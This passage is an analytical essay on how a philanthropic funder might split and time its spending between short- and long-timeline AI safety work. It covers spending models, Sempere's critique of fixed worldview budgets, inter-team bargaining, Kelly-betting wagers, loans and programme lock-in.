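Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note, gives the most detailed case against assuming that early scenarios offer more leverage. It compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, fewer people are working on the problem and there is more risk of AI takeover to remove. But preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future it saves, and that future could still go badly through a coup, a war or a hasty choice of values.

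Two people separately guessed the chances of avoiding each of these other failures and multiplied them together. On their figures, the future after an averted takeover is worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one. A donor who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. The note puts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 at 55–90%. The top of that range should be about 75%, because one person's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the printed 0.14. Forethought warns that the same people might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

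The note concludes that researchers who can start work immediately should concentrate on the early scenario, while funders should look closer to 2035. Its main reason is that tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly, but a funder with 100 million a year hardly has this problem. For a funder setting its shares in 2026, both the 2027 and the 2035 scenarios also fall within the ten years that define its short-timeline bucket. The note is therefore mostly advice about what that bucket should buy, and it favours projects that mature over several years. The part that supports the long-timeline bucket is about work on how well the future goes if there is no takeover, such as protecting institutions against coups. That work matters only if humanity keeps control, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI arrives late. Even so, adjustments of 30–90% are much smaller than the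 fourfold drop that would keep the target at 20%.

The same progress that shortens a timeline can also make AI safety research more productive. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, expected returns to technical work to keep growing as models became capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions of danger. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by early 2025 the main constraint had shifted from useful lines of research to money and talent. If that is right, a rises along with p. Rising productivity could also be a reason to hold money back until the models improve further. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar choice, in which an AI developer decides when to pause and put its computing power into safety research. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge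 gained early would have faded by the time it was needed. In the paper's main scenario, even a tripling of research productivity during the takeoff did not change the best time to start. This result applies to developers, who, unlike foundations, control when their own models advance.

Many grants do some good in both cases. A commenter on the forum copy of Ord's *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to long ones, with less transfer in the other direction. If each dollar in the short-timeline bucket also does the work of c dollars in the long-timeline bucket when AI comes late, then with equal stakes the target share becomes p/(1 − c), up to a maximum of 100%. With c at 0.2, the target rises from 25% to 62.5% as the credence p rises from 20% to 50%. If instead only the long-timeline grants transfer, at the same rate, the target at a 50% credence is 37.5%.

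For some grants, the funder should do the work for a near date first, because work for a distant date can be done later if there is time. But Forethought points out that building up AI safety research in China or recruiting students takes many years, so a funder that postpones such work until it is sure it has time may start too late.

Sorting grants by cause can also put urgent work in the long-timeline bucket. The example puts pandemic preparedness there because much of it is slow, but part of it may be urgent for the same reason as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team warned in its 2026 call for proposals that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, which introduces a new training programme, similarly argues that AI may be increasing biological risk and that work in the field has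 unusually high leverage now. The team and the fellowship are both recruiting people or projects, so they have an interest in making biosecurity sound urgent, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is real, a shorter timeline favours stockpiling protective masks over slowly reforming health agencies, though both are pandemic work. The funder should then move the masks and their budget into the short-timeline bucket. A funder that sorted grants into "AI" and "everything else" would instead cut the mask budget as masks became more valuable.

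Money from other donors could change the target more than any of these arguments. If returns depend on everything spent in a field, the funder should aim to bring the combined total to the target split. Suppose other donors also spend 100 million a year, 20 on short-timeline work and 80 on long-timeline work. At a credence of 20% with equal stakes, the funder's own 20/80 is right. When its credence rises to 50%, its best response depends on what the others do:

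| What other donors do | Their spending, short/long | The funder's best split |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their old split | 20/80 | 80/20 |
| They also move to equal shares | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| They move, and new donors add 100 million to short-timeline work | 150/50 | 0/100 |

The last row is now a realistic possibility. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to AI safety, security and field-building are on track to pass $1 billion this year, and it expects more philanthropic money to follow. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a platform that funds AI safety projects, predicted that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for safety. A funder that believed in short timelines might then do the most good by paying for what everyone else had stopped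 funding. But the calculation holds only if one donor's grants can replace another's and the promised money arrives in time. Coefficient Giving says it doesn't know how much will come or when. A funder can count grants already committed in full and discount the rest heavily, which in most cases will leave its target above 20%.

### Models of how fast to spend

The share formula takes the yearly budget as given. A separate group of models asks how quickly a funder should spend money it has already set aside for AI. The best known appeared in October 2022, when Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder controlling all philanthropic money for reducing AI risk. Each year it spends some on research, some on influence over AI developers, and saves the rest. Its money M follows

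dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

where r is the rate of growth and x_R and x_I are spending on research and influence. The stock of research R follows

dR/dt = x_R^η · R^α + λR

In this equation, η sets the diminishing returns, α determines whether research gets cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates, and λ accounts for old results going out of date. Cook set η at 0.3, the exponent that Karnofsky's guess implies. Influence follows a similar equation, but it fades faster and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance that AI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness when AGI arrives. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the funder's timeline.

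The best schedule for 2022–2030 had these average yearly rates, as a percentage of the funder's capital:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The figures are approximate, and another passage gives about 6.5% for the last cell. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were then spending at most 3% a year. The best schedule scored 39% higher than constant spending of 4% at medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but less than 2% higher in the hard case with a 2050 median. In every scenario, about half the money went to research and half to influence, so in this model timelines changed the pace of spending much more than its division.

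The S-shaped curve also conflicts with the share formula's assumption of logarithmic returns, under which the first dollars always achieve the most. A funder on the flat early part of an S-shaped curve gets little from its first dollars and more from later ones, so it may do best to save until it can reach the steep part. If AI safety has a threshold like this, splitting a small budget into buckets could leave each with too little money to achieve much.

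The model's exact numbers are less reliable than the direction of its results. It has around 40 inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It has no separate term for safety research that other people would do anyway, which the pair considered its biggest weakness. A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% yearly discount rate was much too high. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* describes an alternative version in which a team chooses between building its capacity and "crunching", or using that capacity for directly useful work. The best plan in that version began maximum crunching only after the most likely date for AGI had passed, and the same reader wondered whether this result was absurd enough to count against the whole model.

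One of the inputs soon became outdated. The pair estimated that the effective altruism community had 32.3 billion dollars, up from 10 billion in 2015, and inferred growth of about 20% a year, slowing later. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up 17 billion of that total, but his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives growth of about 7%. In the model, lower growth slowed the best spending schedule but left it above the 3% that donors were spending. A smaller endowment also favoured saving, so the highest rates in the table were probably too high.

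*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model in which shorter timelines also call for faster spending, but the rates are much lower. The recommended rate peaks at about 3% a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and is 5% a year for the first decade if the median is ten years away. Cook and Corlouer's rates for a 2030 median were five to seven times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from how unspent money is valued. In the simpler model, donors still value whatever they have left after a safe AGI arrives. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value and recommended spending far more each decade, sometimes everything. Cook and Corlouer also assume that the funder has no use for money after AGI. That assumption is reasonable for a budget reserved for AI safety but poor for a foundation's whole endowment, which is presumably why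 they thought their model fitted best within a divided budget such as Open Philanthropy's.

To combine the two kinds of model, suppose the funder in the example has an endowment of 2 billion dollars, reserves 20% of it for the short-timeline bucket, and spends 5% of everything each year. The bucket then holds 400 million and pays out 20 million a year, as before. At Cook and Corlouer's rates for medium difficulty, it would pay out 48 million a year with a median of 2040 and 120 million with a median of 2030. AI spending could therefore rise sixfold without any change in the bucket's share of capital. But at that rate the bucket would shrink by about a quarter each year, even if its investments earned 8.5%. Within a few years the funder would have to decide whether to refill it from the long-timeline bucket, and so what share of capital each bucket should have.

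Later economic models mostly address decision-makers other than funders. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) studies how a regulator might set the split of computing power between safety research and other uses, and cites a 2025 paper by Jones on how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Funders have relied more on practical arguments. In March 2025, Berger called it a "central (and open) question" whether Open Philanthropy should advise its main donor to spend significantly faster. By autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving had decided that money received now was worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and grow before the expected wave of donations. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) adds that some political opportunities would close with the American midterm elections, though the post is an appeal for donations, which is a reason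 to stress urgency. Both arguments favour spending sooner even at a fixed share, provided that someone can find good grants in time. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time.

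## Inconsistency under fixed shares, and agreements that could repair it

To estimate how much good it loses by keeping its budget shares fixed, a funder needs a credence and a way to compare good done in one bucket with good done in the other, and it may trust neither. Nuño Sempere found a fault in fixed budgets that doesn't depend on either. It appears whenever opportunities in two areas improve and worsen at different times.

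### One dollar out, one dollar back

Suppose that in year 1 the last dollar in the short-timeline bucket buys 2 units of good and the last dollar in the long-timeline bucket buys 10, each measured by that bucket's own standard. This could happen if few AI safety groups are ready for money yet and a vaccine programme is about to expand. By year 2, several safety groups have opened and the vaccine programme has nearly all the money it can use, so the last dollar buys 5 units in the short-timeline bucket or 4 in the long-timeline bucket. The funder keeps its 20/80 split in both years. It could instead move one dollar from the short-timeline bucket to the long-timeline bucket in year 1 and move one dollar back in year 2.

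| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline units | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Long-timeline units | +10 | −4 | +6 |

Both buckets do more good than before, and nobody had to decide how many long-timeline units a short-timeline unit is worth. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party gains and none loses.

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere makes the same point by inferring exchange rates from a funder's choices. He calls the units of two cause areas "reds" and "greens". If a funder passes over a grant worth 2 reds to make an equally large one worth 10 greens, it must value 10 greens more than 2 reds. If it also prefers 3 reds to 5 greens, then it values a green at between 0.2 and 0.6 of a red. When budgets stay fixed but the available grants change, the next year's choices can imply a range that doesn't overlap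 with this one. The choices of the funder in the example conflict in the same way. In year 1 it buys 2 short-timeline units when it could have had 10 long-timeline ones, as if a short unit were worth at least 5 long ones. In year 2 it buys 4 long units when it could have had 5 short ones, as if a short unit were worth at most 0.8 of a long one.

Both buckets would still gain if the long-timeline bucket gave back anything between $0.40 and $2.50 in year 2 for each dollar it got in year 1. Sempere dislikes having such a wide range. He calls a negotiated rate "dangling" because it depends on who bargains harder, and he suspects that most funders would do better to ask themselves how much they value each outcome.

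For timelines, the funder can put both buckets on a common measure. A short-timeline unit is useful only if AI arrives early, so at a credence of 20% and equal stakes it is worth a quarter of a long-timeline unit. The last dollar then does more good in the long-timeline bucket in both years (10 against 0.5 in the first, 4 against 1.25 in the second), so the funder should move money there each year. At a credence of 50%, the units count equally and the swap is exactly right. Even a funder with no common measure can therefore at least make the swap, and a funder with a credence it trusts can sometimes do better.

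### What Sempere's critics replied

Sempere also posted his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2023, where Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that constant yearly budgets cause the same problem under a single worldview. In the earlier example, the short-timeline team could save a dollar from year 1 and spend it in year 2, losing 2 units and gaining 5. The long-timeline team could spend a dollar of its year 2 budget in year 1, gaining 10 and losing 4. These are the same gains as before, without any trade between the teams. A funder that fixes each bucket's share of capital, but lets staff choose when to spend it, can therefore avoid much of the loss. Ngo still favoured some trade between worldviews because it saves the cost of lending and borrowing.

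Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, raised a fair objection to Sempere's remedy of equalising the value of the last dollar across years as well as across areas. A foundation's total budget changes from year to year. When money is short, as it was after FTX collapsed, the last dollar should do more good everywhere, so it makes no sense to hold its value constant over time. Sempere answered that a funder could use expected values instead, but admitted that this would need forecasting infrastructure that doesn't exist. The objection doesn't apply to the swap, which depends only on the ratio between the two buckets' yields. If a smaller budget had doubled both yields in year 2, to 4 and 20, the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 5 and no exchange could have helped both sides.

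Tadepalli thought stability mattered more. He wrote that if the animal welfare budget swung between 100 million, 20 million and 300 million dollars, organisations in the field would struggle to get started at all. Sempere agreed, and suggested separating committed money from floating money or resetting the shares every few years. He said that he was criticising the framework, and that how a funder applies it is a separate matter. This concedes more than he suggests, because the gain from the swap comes entirely from moving money between years, and anything that limits those movements also limits the gain.

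Estimation also costs money. In a footnote to *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere considers whether the research could cost more than it gains, and guesses that better estimates would cost under 10 million dollars. That is little for a foundation with tens of billions, but a tenth of a year's budget for the funder in the example. The funder would also have to predict next year's opportunities, which is harder than judging this year's. If it moves a dollar in year 1, and in year 2 the last dollar buys 1 short-timeline unit or 12 long-timeline ones, moving the dollar back as promised would leave the short-timeline bucket 1 unit worse off over the two years and the long-timeline bucket 2 units worse off.

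The most fundamental reply was that a funder's values may have no single exchange rate. Ngo sees worldview diversification as a way to combine the preferences of several agents, which need not look like maximising any one quantity. Michael St Jules, another commenter, argued that Sempere had assumed away the main difficulty of moral uncertainty, which is that there may be no uncontroversial common scale, and that choosing among candidate scales raises much the same problem. Sempere replied that Open Philanthropy's money came from one person, and he would be surprised if that person wanted to pass up Pareto improvements. Ngo said that one person can hold several worldviews. He accepted that fixed buckets have unappealing results, but thought that funders run into more problems of a different kind as they get closer to pure maximisation.

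This reply works as an objection to Sempere's preferred solution, but it is much weaker against his diagnosis of the problem, since the swap needed no exchange rate. It also has little force for timelines, where a credence provides an exchange rate.

Sempere's example applies better to timelines than to animals. He imagined that every animal except one koala had died, and that the animal welfare bucket still spent its whole budget on the koala. St Jules replied that buckets should follow moral views rather than causes. A view that gives weight to animals also gives weight to people, so its bucket would then fund work that helps people. A timeline bucket has no second cause to fund. If it became nearly certain that transformative AI was decades away, a team that may fund only short-timeline work would still spend 20 million dollars a year on it.

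### Wasteful shares and broken promises

The inconsistency Sempere describes is between exchange rates, which is different from dynamic inconsistency. A funder is dynamically inconsistent when it makes a plan that it will predictably want to abandon later, even if nothing unforeseen happens. Trustees who permanently fix the split at 20/80 and keep to it waste money, but they are not dynamically inconsistent, because they do what they said they would do. A funder is dynamically inconsistent if it announces a fixed split while knowing that it will override the split at the next review if the news is big enough.

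Suppose a funder has a 20% credence in short timelines, and a striking run of AI results has a 50% chance of appearing next year if timelines are short and a 12.5% chance if they are long. The overall chance of the results is then 20%. If they appear, the funder's credence rises to 50%. If they don't, it must fall, here to 12.5%, because the average of the two later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current one. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the best budget split in each case matches the credence.

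| | Chance | Best split | Cost of keeping 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results appear | 20% | 50/50 | 20% of the budget |
| They don't appear | 80% | 12.5/87.5 | 1.9% of the budget |

Keeping the split at 20/80 permanently, rather than setting it according to the evidence, is as bad in expectation as losing about 6% of the budget. About three quarters of that loss comes from the case that happens one time in five.

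If the funder can foresee this, so can its staff. They know that keeping the promise would lose a fifth of the budget's value if the results appear, so the funder would be tempted to break it. They also know that if the results don't appear, the funder may not bother to adjust for a 1.9% gain. A promise that the funder breaks only for big news is worse for the long-timeline team than it looks. That team expects 80 million dollars a year under either a true fixed split or the plan that follows the evidence (a fifth of 50 plus four fifths of 87.5). But if the funder moves to 50/50 on the striking results and otherwise stays at 20/80, the team's expected budget is only 74 million, so an honest statement of the contingent plan would have served the team better than the promise.

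A funder that updates by Bayes' rule and has stable values will want to carry out its contingent plan when the time comes. Write e for what the funder will observe, P(e) for its chance, p_e for the credence after seeing it and s_e for the share that the plan then gives to the short-timeline bucket. Leaving out a constant for the size of the budget, the value of the plan today is

V = Σ P(e) · [p_e ln s_e + (1 − p_e) ln(1 − s_e)]

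Each share s_e appears in only one term, so the funder's best plan is to choose each s_e to maximize the bracket in that term. After seeing e, the funder maximizes the same bracket without the factor P(e). Removing that constant doesn't change which share is best, so the funder will choose the share it planned.

### Where a later self disagrees

The agreement breaks down if the later funder measures good differently. Suppose the credence is 50% and the stakes are equal, so today's trustees want a 50/50 split. They know their successors will give three times as much weight to the stakes if AI comes early, and so will choose 75/25. By the present trustees' values, that is as bad as losing 13% of the budget, so they would give up any smaller part of the budget to bind their successors to the 50/50 split. This conflict arises even though no evidence about AI has arrived and neither group has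 made a mistake in reasoning.

A funder that expects to overreact to future news is in a similar position, since its later credence will differ from the one Bayes' rule would give. The formula also leaves out people who act on the plan before the evidence arrives. If a laboratory builds a new wing because the funder promised it five years of steady funding, the promise will already have influenced that decision by the time the funder considers breaking it.

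Setting budget shares by credence in moral views creates a further problem when those credences change. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend the idea that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of their resources as that theory recommends, at least as a starting point. Representatives of the theories can then make contracts with each other. Suppose the representative of an animal-inclusive view gives up money this year in return for more next year, but by then the funder has lost most of its credence in that view. The funder must either repay the debt by spending money on a view it has mostly abandoned, or refuse to pay, in which case no representative will lend again.

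The result of such bargaining can also depend on how many decisions the representatives take at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She splits her credence equally between a utilitarian theory, which gives most weight to where the money goes, and a common-sense theory, which gives most weight to not killing. If the representatives bargain over both choices together, each gets its way on the choice that matters most under its theory: Jenny doesn't kill, and the money goes to reducing extinction risk. If they bargain over one choice at a time, they settle each by a coin toss.

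The two-year example has the same structure. In year 1 taken alone, the short-timeline team loses 2 units and gains nothing from moving a dollar, so it refuses. The gains of 3 and 6 units are possible only if the teams can bargain over both years.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at that moment. For most people, those plans can cover Jenny's two choices but not the rest of a lifetime. For a foundation, the answer seems to depend on whether it can bind itself, since a funder that will reopen the budget next January can't really decide on a two-year exchange now.

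Another feature of their model suits moral views better than forecasts. If one theory's representative multiplies all the theory's values by ten, the bargain does not change, so no representative can win the whole budget by claiming enormous stakes. When the disagreement is about dates, the stakes are part of what the funder must estimate, so the split should change if three times as much is at stake when AI comes early.

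### Deals that move money with the risk

In 2018 Karnofsky proposed a deal between a long-termist and a near-termist bucket. The long-termist bucket would get more than its original share if the estimated risk that civilisation permanently collapses within a hundred years rose above X%, and the near-termist bucket would get more if that risk fell below Y%. He thought it was easy to imagine values of X and Y at which both sides would expect to gain.

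Both sides can gain from such a deal even if they agree about the risk. Suppose both give even odds to a high and a low estimate, and that a long-termist dollar does three times as much good if the estimate is high, while a near-termist dollar does the same good either way. The long-termist side could then offer 1.50 dollars in the low-risk case for every dollar it receives in the high-risk case. The near-termist side expects to gain 25 cents (half of 1.50 minus half of 1). The long-termist side expects to gain 75 cents' worth of good, measured by what its dollars achieve when the risk is low, because the deal moves money to the case where its dollars do the most good.

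For the funder in the worked example, the plan of 50/50 after striking results and 12.5/87.5 without them is already a deal of this sort, though no one has to negotiate it because there is only one set of goals. The weak point in both cases is the estimate that triggers the payment, because the staff who would receive the money usually know the subject best and will help produce the estimate. Ngo suggested that people with an AI risk worldview should make concrete predictions in advance about what would make them more or less alarmed. He warned that this would take a lot of new intellectual work and that the scheme would no longer be simple.

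Karnofsky also wanted the funder to enforce what he called fairness agreements, the terms the worldviews would have agreed to when they knew less, for example before anyone had studied the major global risks. Under such an agreement, the long-termist bucket gets more if the risks turn out larger than anyone would have guessed, and less if they turn out smaller. He saw room for other ideas of fairness too, such as favouring the neglected one of two equally appealing worldviews if 99% of the world's philanthropy followed the other. He felt unsettled about how to find such agreements in practice.

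A funder that relies on a hypothetical deal has to decide, after the event, what the parties knew and believed. Once the striking results have appeared, for example, it might ask what its two teams would have agreed to a year earlier. If both teams had used the funder's own probabilities, they would have settled on 50/50. If the short-timeline team had been more confident in short timelines than the funder, it would have wanted to bet, and the right split would depend on the odds it could have got. If the teams had already known the results, they would have had nothing to insure against. The funder can justify nearly any share by choosing among these assumptions, which is a good reason to write the terms down beforehand.

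### A wager between the two teams

When the parties hold different beliefs, fixed shares are inefficient even by the parties' own standards. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers a machine that acts over time for two people who disagree about the world. An efficient policy is one that can't be improved for one person without making the other worse off. To follow such a policy, the machine has to judge how well a decision serves each person by that person's own beliefs, and adjust each person's priority in proportion to how well those beliefs predicted what it has since observed. If the two people share the same beliefs, their priorities never change, although the machine can still spend more on one person's aims when the opportunities there improve. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) applies this to contracts, arguing that an efficient agreement between people with different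 beliefs tends to contain a bet, whether or not they notice it. Making the bet explicit might help them to agree.

Suppose the two teams bet on whether any AI system will pass a public test of ability by the end of next year. The short-timeline team, with 20 million dollars, gives this an 80% chance. The long-timeline team, with 80 million, gives it 30%. They trade tickets that pay one dollar if a system passes. Each team maximises the expected logarithm of its budget, which is called Kelly betting. A team that maximised only expected dollars would stake everything. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that the price at which all bets match is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their money. Here that is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, or 40 cents a ticket.

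A Kelly bettor whose probability p is above the price m stakes the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their money. The short-timeline team therefore stakes two thirds of its budget, or 13.3 million dollars. The long-timeline team, whose p is below m, bets the other way and stakes (m − p)/m, which is a quarter of its budget, or 20 million. The winner takes the pot of 33.3 million.

| Millions of dollars | Before | Stake | If a system passes | If none passes |
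|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline team | 20 | 13.3 | 40 | 6.7 |
| Long-timeline team | 80 | 20 | 60 | 93.3 |

If we treat the old shares as probabilities, 20% for the short-timeline view and 80% for the other, Bayes' rule gives exactly the shares after the bet. If a system passes, it multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 80/30 and gives 2 to 3, or 40% against 60%. If none passes, it gives about 7% against 93%. The match holds for any number of Kelly bettors. A bettor who starts with share w and gives the outcome probability p ends with wp/m, where the price m is the sum of wp over all bettors. This is Bayes' formula with the bettor's starting share w as the prior probability and the final share as the posterior.

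The funder's spending can follow the evidence even if neither team changes its mind. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors with unchanging beliefs started with equal money and bet on a repeated event. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event had happened, the money was divided among them essentially as Bayes' rule would have divided it.

They also prove a guarantee that holds for any series of outcomes. In the example, the blended forecast must give the actual outcomes at least a fifth of the probability the short-timeline team gave them, and at least four fifths of the probability the long-timeline team gave them. The starting shares therefore limit how much worse the blend can do than the better team.

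The funder could have got the same shares by taking 80% and 30% as its estimates of how likely the result was under each view and applying Bayes' rule itself. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, this is the same as continuous updating. But under the wager, both teams have to name their probabilities before the result is in, and a careless number costs them money. Neither condition applies to a funder that works out a Bayes factor after a surprising result. The funder can get part of the benefit without betting by asking both teams for written probabilities in advance and applying Bayes' rule to them.

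The match with Bayes' rule depends on how the teams bet. Suppose money is twice as useful to the short-timeline team if a system passes, because it would have more urgent work to fund. The team should then bet as if it gave the event an 89% chance. The shares become about 43/57 if a system passes and 4/96 if none does, so they reflect need as well as belief. Even teams with identical forecasts could have reason to bet this way, much as people buy insurance even when they agree with the insurer about the risk.

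Full Kelly betting can also shrink the losing team's budget severely. If two such tests in a row went against the short-timeline team, with the same probabilities each time, its budget would fall from 20 million dollars to 2 million, which is hardly enough to keep a team together. A common precaution is to stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. If both teams staked half, the shares would become 30/70 or about 13/87, halfway between the old shares and the full adjustment. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets this way acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between their own and the market's. In their simulation, though, betting a fifth of the Kelly amount changed how past results affected the price, as well as making each step smaller. The price stayed more volatile than the observed frequency of the event and behaved roughly as if each result counted 4% less with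 every round that passed.

Perhaps the teams shouldn't disagree so much. In theory, rational people trading with each other should treat the market price as better informed than their own opinions and stop trading, though Beygelzimer and colleagues note that people do trade in practice. Two teams in one building can read the same papers and question each other before betting. If they converge on a probability, they have nothing left to bet on, and the funder can use their shared forecast. A wager is most useful if they still give 80% and 30%, which would be the sort of stubborn disagreement that Cotra described.

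### Loans, default and enforcement

The short-timeline team, which thinks the next ten years are crucial, could borrow 30 million dollars from the long-timeline team this year to bring the split to 50/50, and promise to repay it in year 11 if transformative AI has not arrived. In the simplified example this suits both teams, because the long-timeline team loses the money only if AI comes early, when its grants would have done no good anyway. Real programmes, however, can do good before AI arrives. A vaccine platform can save lives in year 3 whatever happens in year 9, so the long-timeline team may well lose something it valued.

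The short-timeline team has to repay only if AI is late, and by then it may not have the money. Ten years without transformative AI will probably have weakened its case for funding. If the funder has meanwhile cut the team's share to 5% of the budget, the team receives 5 million dollars a year, and repaying a single loan of 30 million would take its entire income for six years. If it borrowed 30 million in each of the ten years, it owes 300 million even without interest, or sixty years of income.

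The team could borrow safely against money it was certain to receive. Suppose the funder guaranteed it 20 million dollars a year through the second decade as well. At zero interest, the team could pledge all of that and borrow 20 million a year in the first decade. The split would then be 40/60 for ten years and 0/100 for the next ten. At 5% interest, the team could borrow about 12 million a year against the same pledge. But a funder that follows the evidence can't give the guarantee, because it would want to cut the bucket in exactly the case where the debt falls due.

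The due date can also slip. If the team owes the money once AI no longer seems likely within ten years, it can postpone repayment by saying every year that the next ten years are the crucial ones. Ngo described a similar case, in which people with an AI risk worldview grow more alarmed each year, borrow more and more from the animal welfare budget, and promise to repay it when they become less alarmed. He argued that buckets exist partly to protect other causes in case the AI worldview is badly wrong, so the lenders can't assume that the borrowers' alarm is as likely to fall as to rise. Sempere objected that as people with the AI worldview grow more alarmed, a funder that keeps the animal budget intact gives up, by their estimate, more and more AI risk reduction for each extra benefit to farmed animals.

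Ngo's warning fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the funder's credence should fall in four cases out of five and rise sharply in the fifth. A team that grows more alarmed at every review has either met a remarkable series of surprises or isn't updating as it should. Fixing a calendar date and a public event in the contract prevents the team from postponing repayment, but doesn't provide the money for it.

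A wager is easier to secure because both sides can pay their stakes in advance. The 13.3 million and the 20 million dollars could sit in a separate account until the end of the year and then go to the winner. But this would leave a third of the year's budget unused until then, so the teams would probably want to bet less. The loser also has a reason to dispute whether a system passed the test. *Servant of Many Masters* adds the condition that the parties must still be willing to uphold their agreement after the bets inside it are settled, which holding the money in an account only partly ensures. For example, the long-timeline team might accept the loss of its stake and then ask the funder to make up the difference from next year's budget.

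Separate donors have only their reputations and a few contracts to hold each other to such a deal. A single funder with two buckets can move the money itself, but it can also decline to, and its own beliefs will have just changed when the payment is due. Suppose a new danger appears in the year when the short-timeline team is due to repay. The team will argue that reducing the danger matters more than a promise between colleagues, and a funder that resets its shares by expected value will be inclined to agree. To rule that out, the funder would have to give up control of the money, for instance by donating it outright to an independent fund for long-timeline work. It would then be unable to move those dollars again, however its forecasts changed.

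## Why budgets lag: lock-in and the record of funders

A funder that donates money to an independent fund gives up control of it on purpose. Funders also lose control gradually through lock-in, as staff and grantees arrange their work around a budget share and make it harder to change. The trustees in the worked example could vote in an afternoon to go from 20/80 to 50/50. They would then have to find another 30 million dollars' worth of good AI safety grants every year, which they could do only as fast as they could hire people to find them. They would also have to withdraw 30 million dollars a year from organisations that are counting on it, and the commitments they have already made would limit this.

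### Growing a share

Coefficient Giving said in a May 2026 recruitment notice that each of its grantmakers working on catastrophic risks handles, on average, more than 10 million dollars in grants a year. At 10 million each, the short-timeline bucket has two grantmakers and would need five. The notice called "people, not funding" the teams' biggest bottleneck. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post written from inside the organisation, says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars in an account for another year, and that hiring rounds routinely close with fewer people than planned. Both were written to attract applicants, which gave the writers a reason to stress the shortage, but failed searches also appear elsewhere in the organisation's record.

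The AI progress that persuades a funder to expand its AI programme also makes these people more expensive to hire. Coefficient Giving wrote in a March 2026 letter that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and see that work as about equally useful.

New grantmakers then need organisations to fund. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. According to the letter, many of the best grants came about only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organisation themselves. At first, this takes far more work per dollar than renewing a grant, and both draw on the same limited staff time.

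A funder can lose more by delaying its first hire than by growing slowly afterward. Suppose the funder in the example can add one grantmaker a year, each able to handle 10 million dollars from the start. The short-timeline share is then 30% in the first year, 40% in the second and 50% in the third. With a target of 50% and the logarithmic returns used earlier, the shortfalls cost about 8% of the budget in the first year and 2% in the second, or roughly 10 million dollars in total. If the funder first spends a year reviewing the question and hires nobody, that year costs 20 million dollars, twice as much as the slow growth that follows.

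### Shrinking a share

A funder can cut a programme without hiring anyone, but it has usually committed some of the money already. Suppose it makes three-year grants from its long-timeline bucket, and a third of them expire each year. About 27 million of the bucket's 80 million dollars becomes available each year, so the funder can't cut the bucket to 50 million in the first year even if it renews nothing. If it renews half of what expires, it reaches 50 million in the third year.

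The harm from a cut depends on how much grantees receive from other funders. Going from 80 to 50 million is a 37.5% cut. If it is spread evenly, a laboratory that gets 80% of its money from this funder loses 30% of its income, while one that gets 20% loses 7.5%. Funders that look for neglected problems tend to have grantees that rely heavily on them, because they chose fields where few others were giving. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, itself included, partly so that the field can withstand a funder changing course. It is offering money to start new funds and will favour those that could absorb at least 100 million dollars from other donors.

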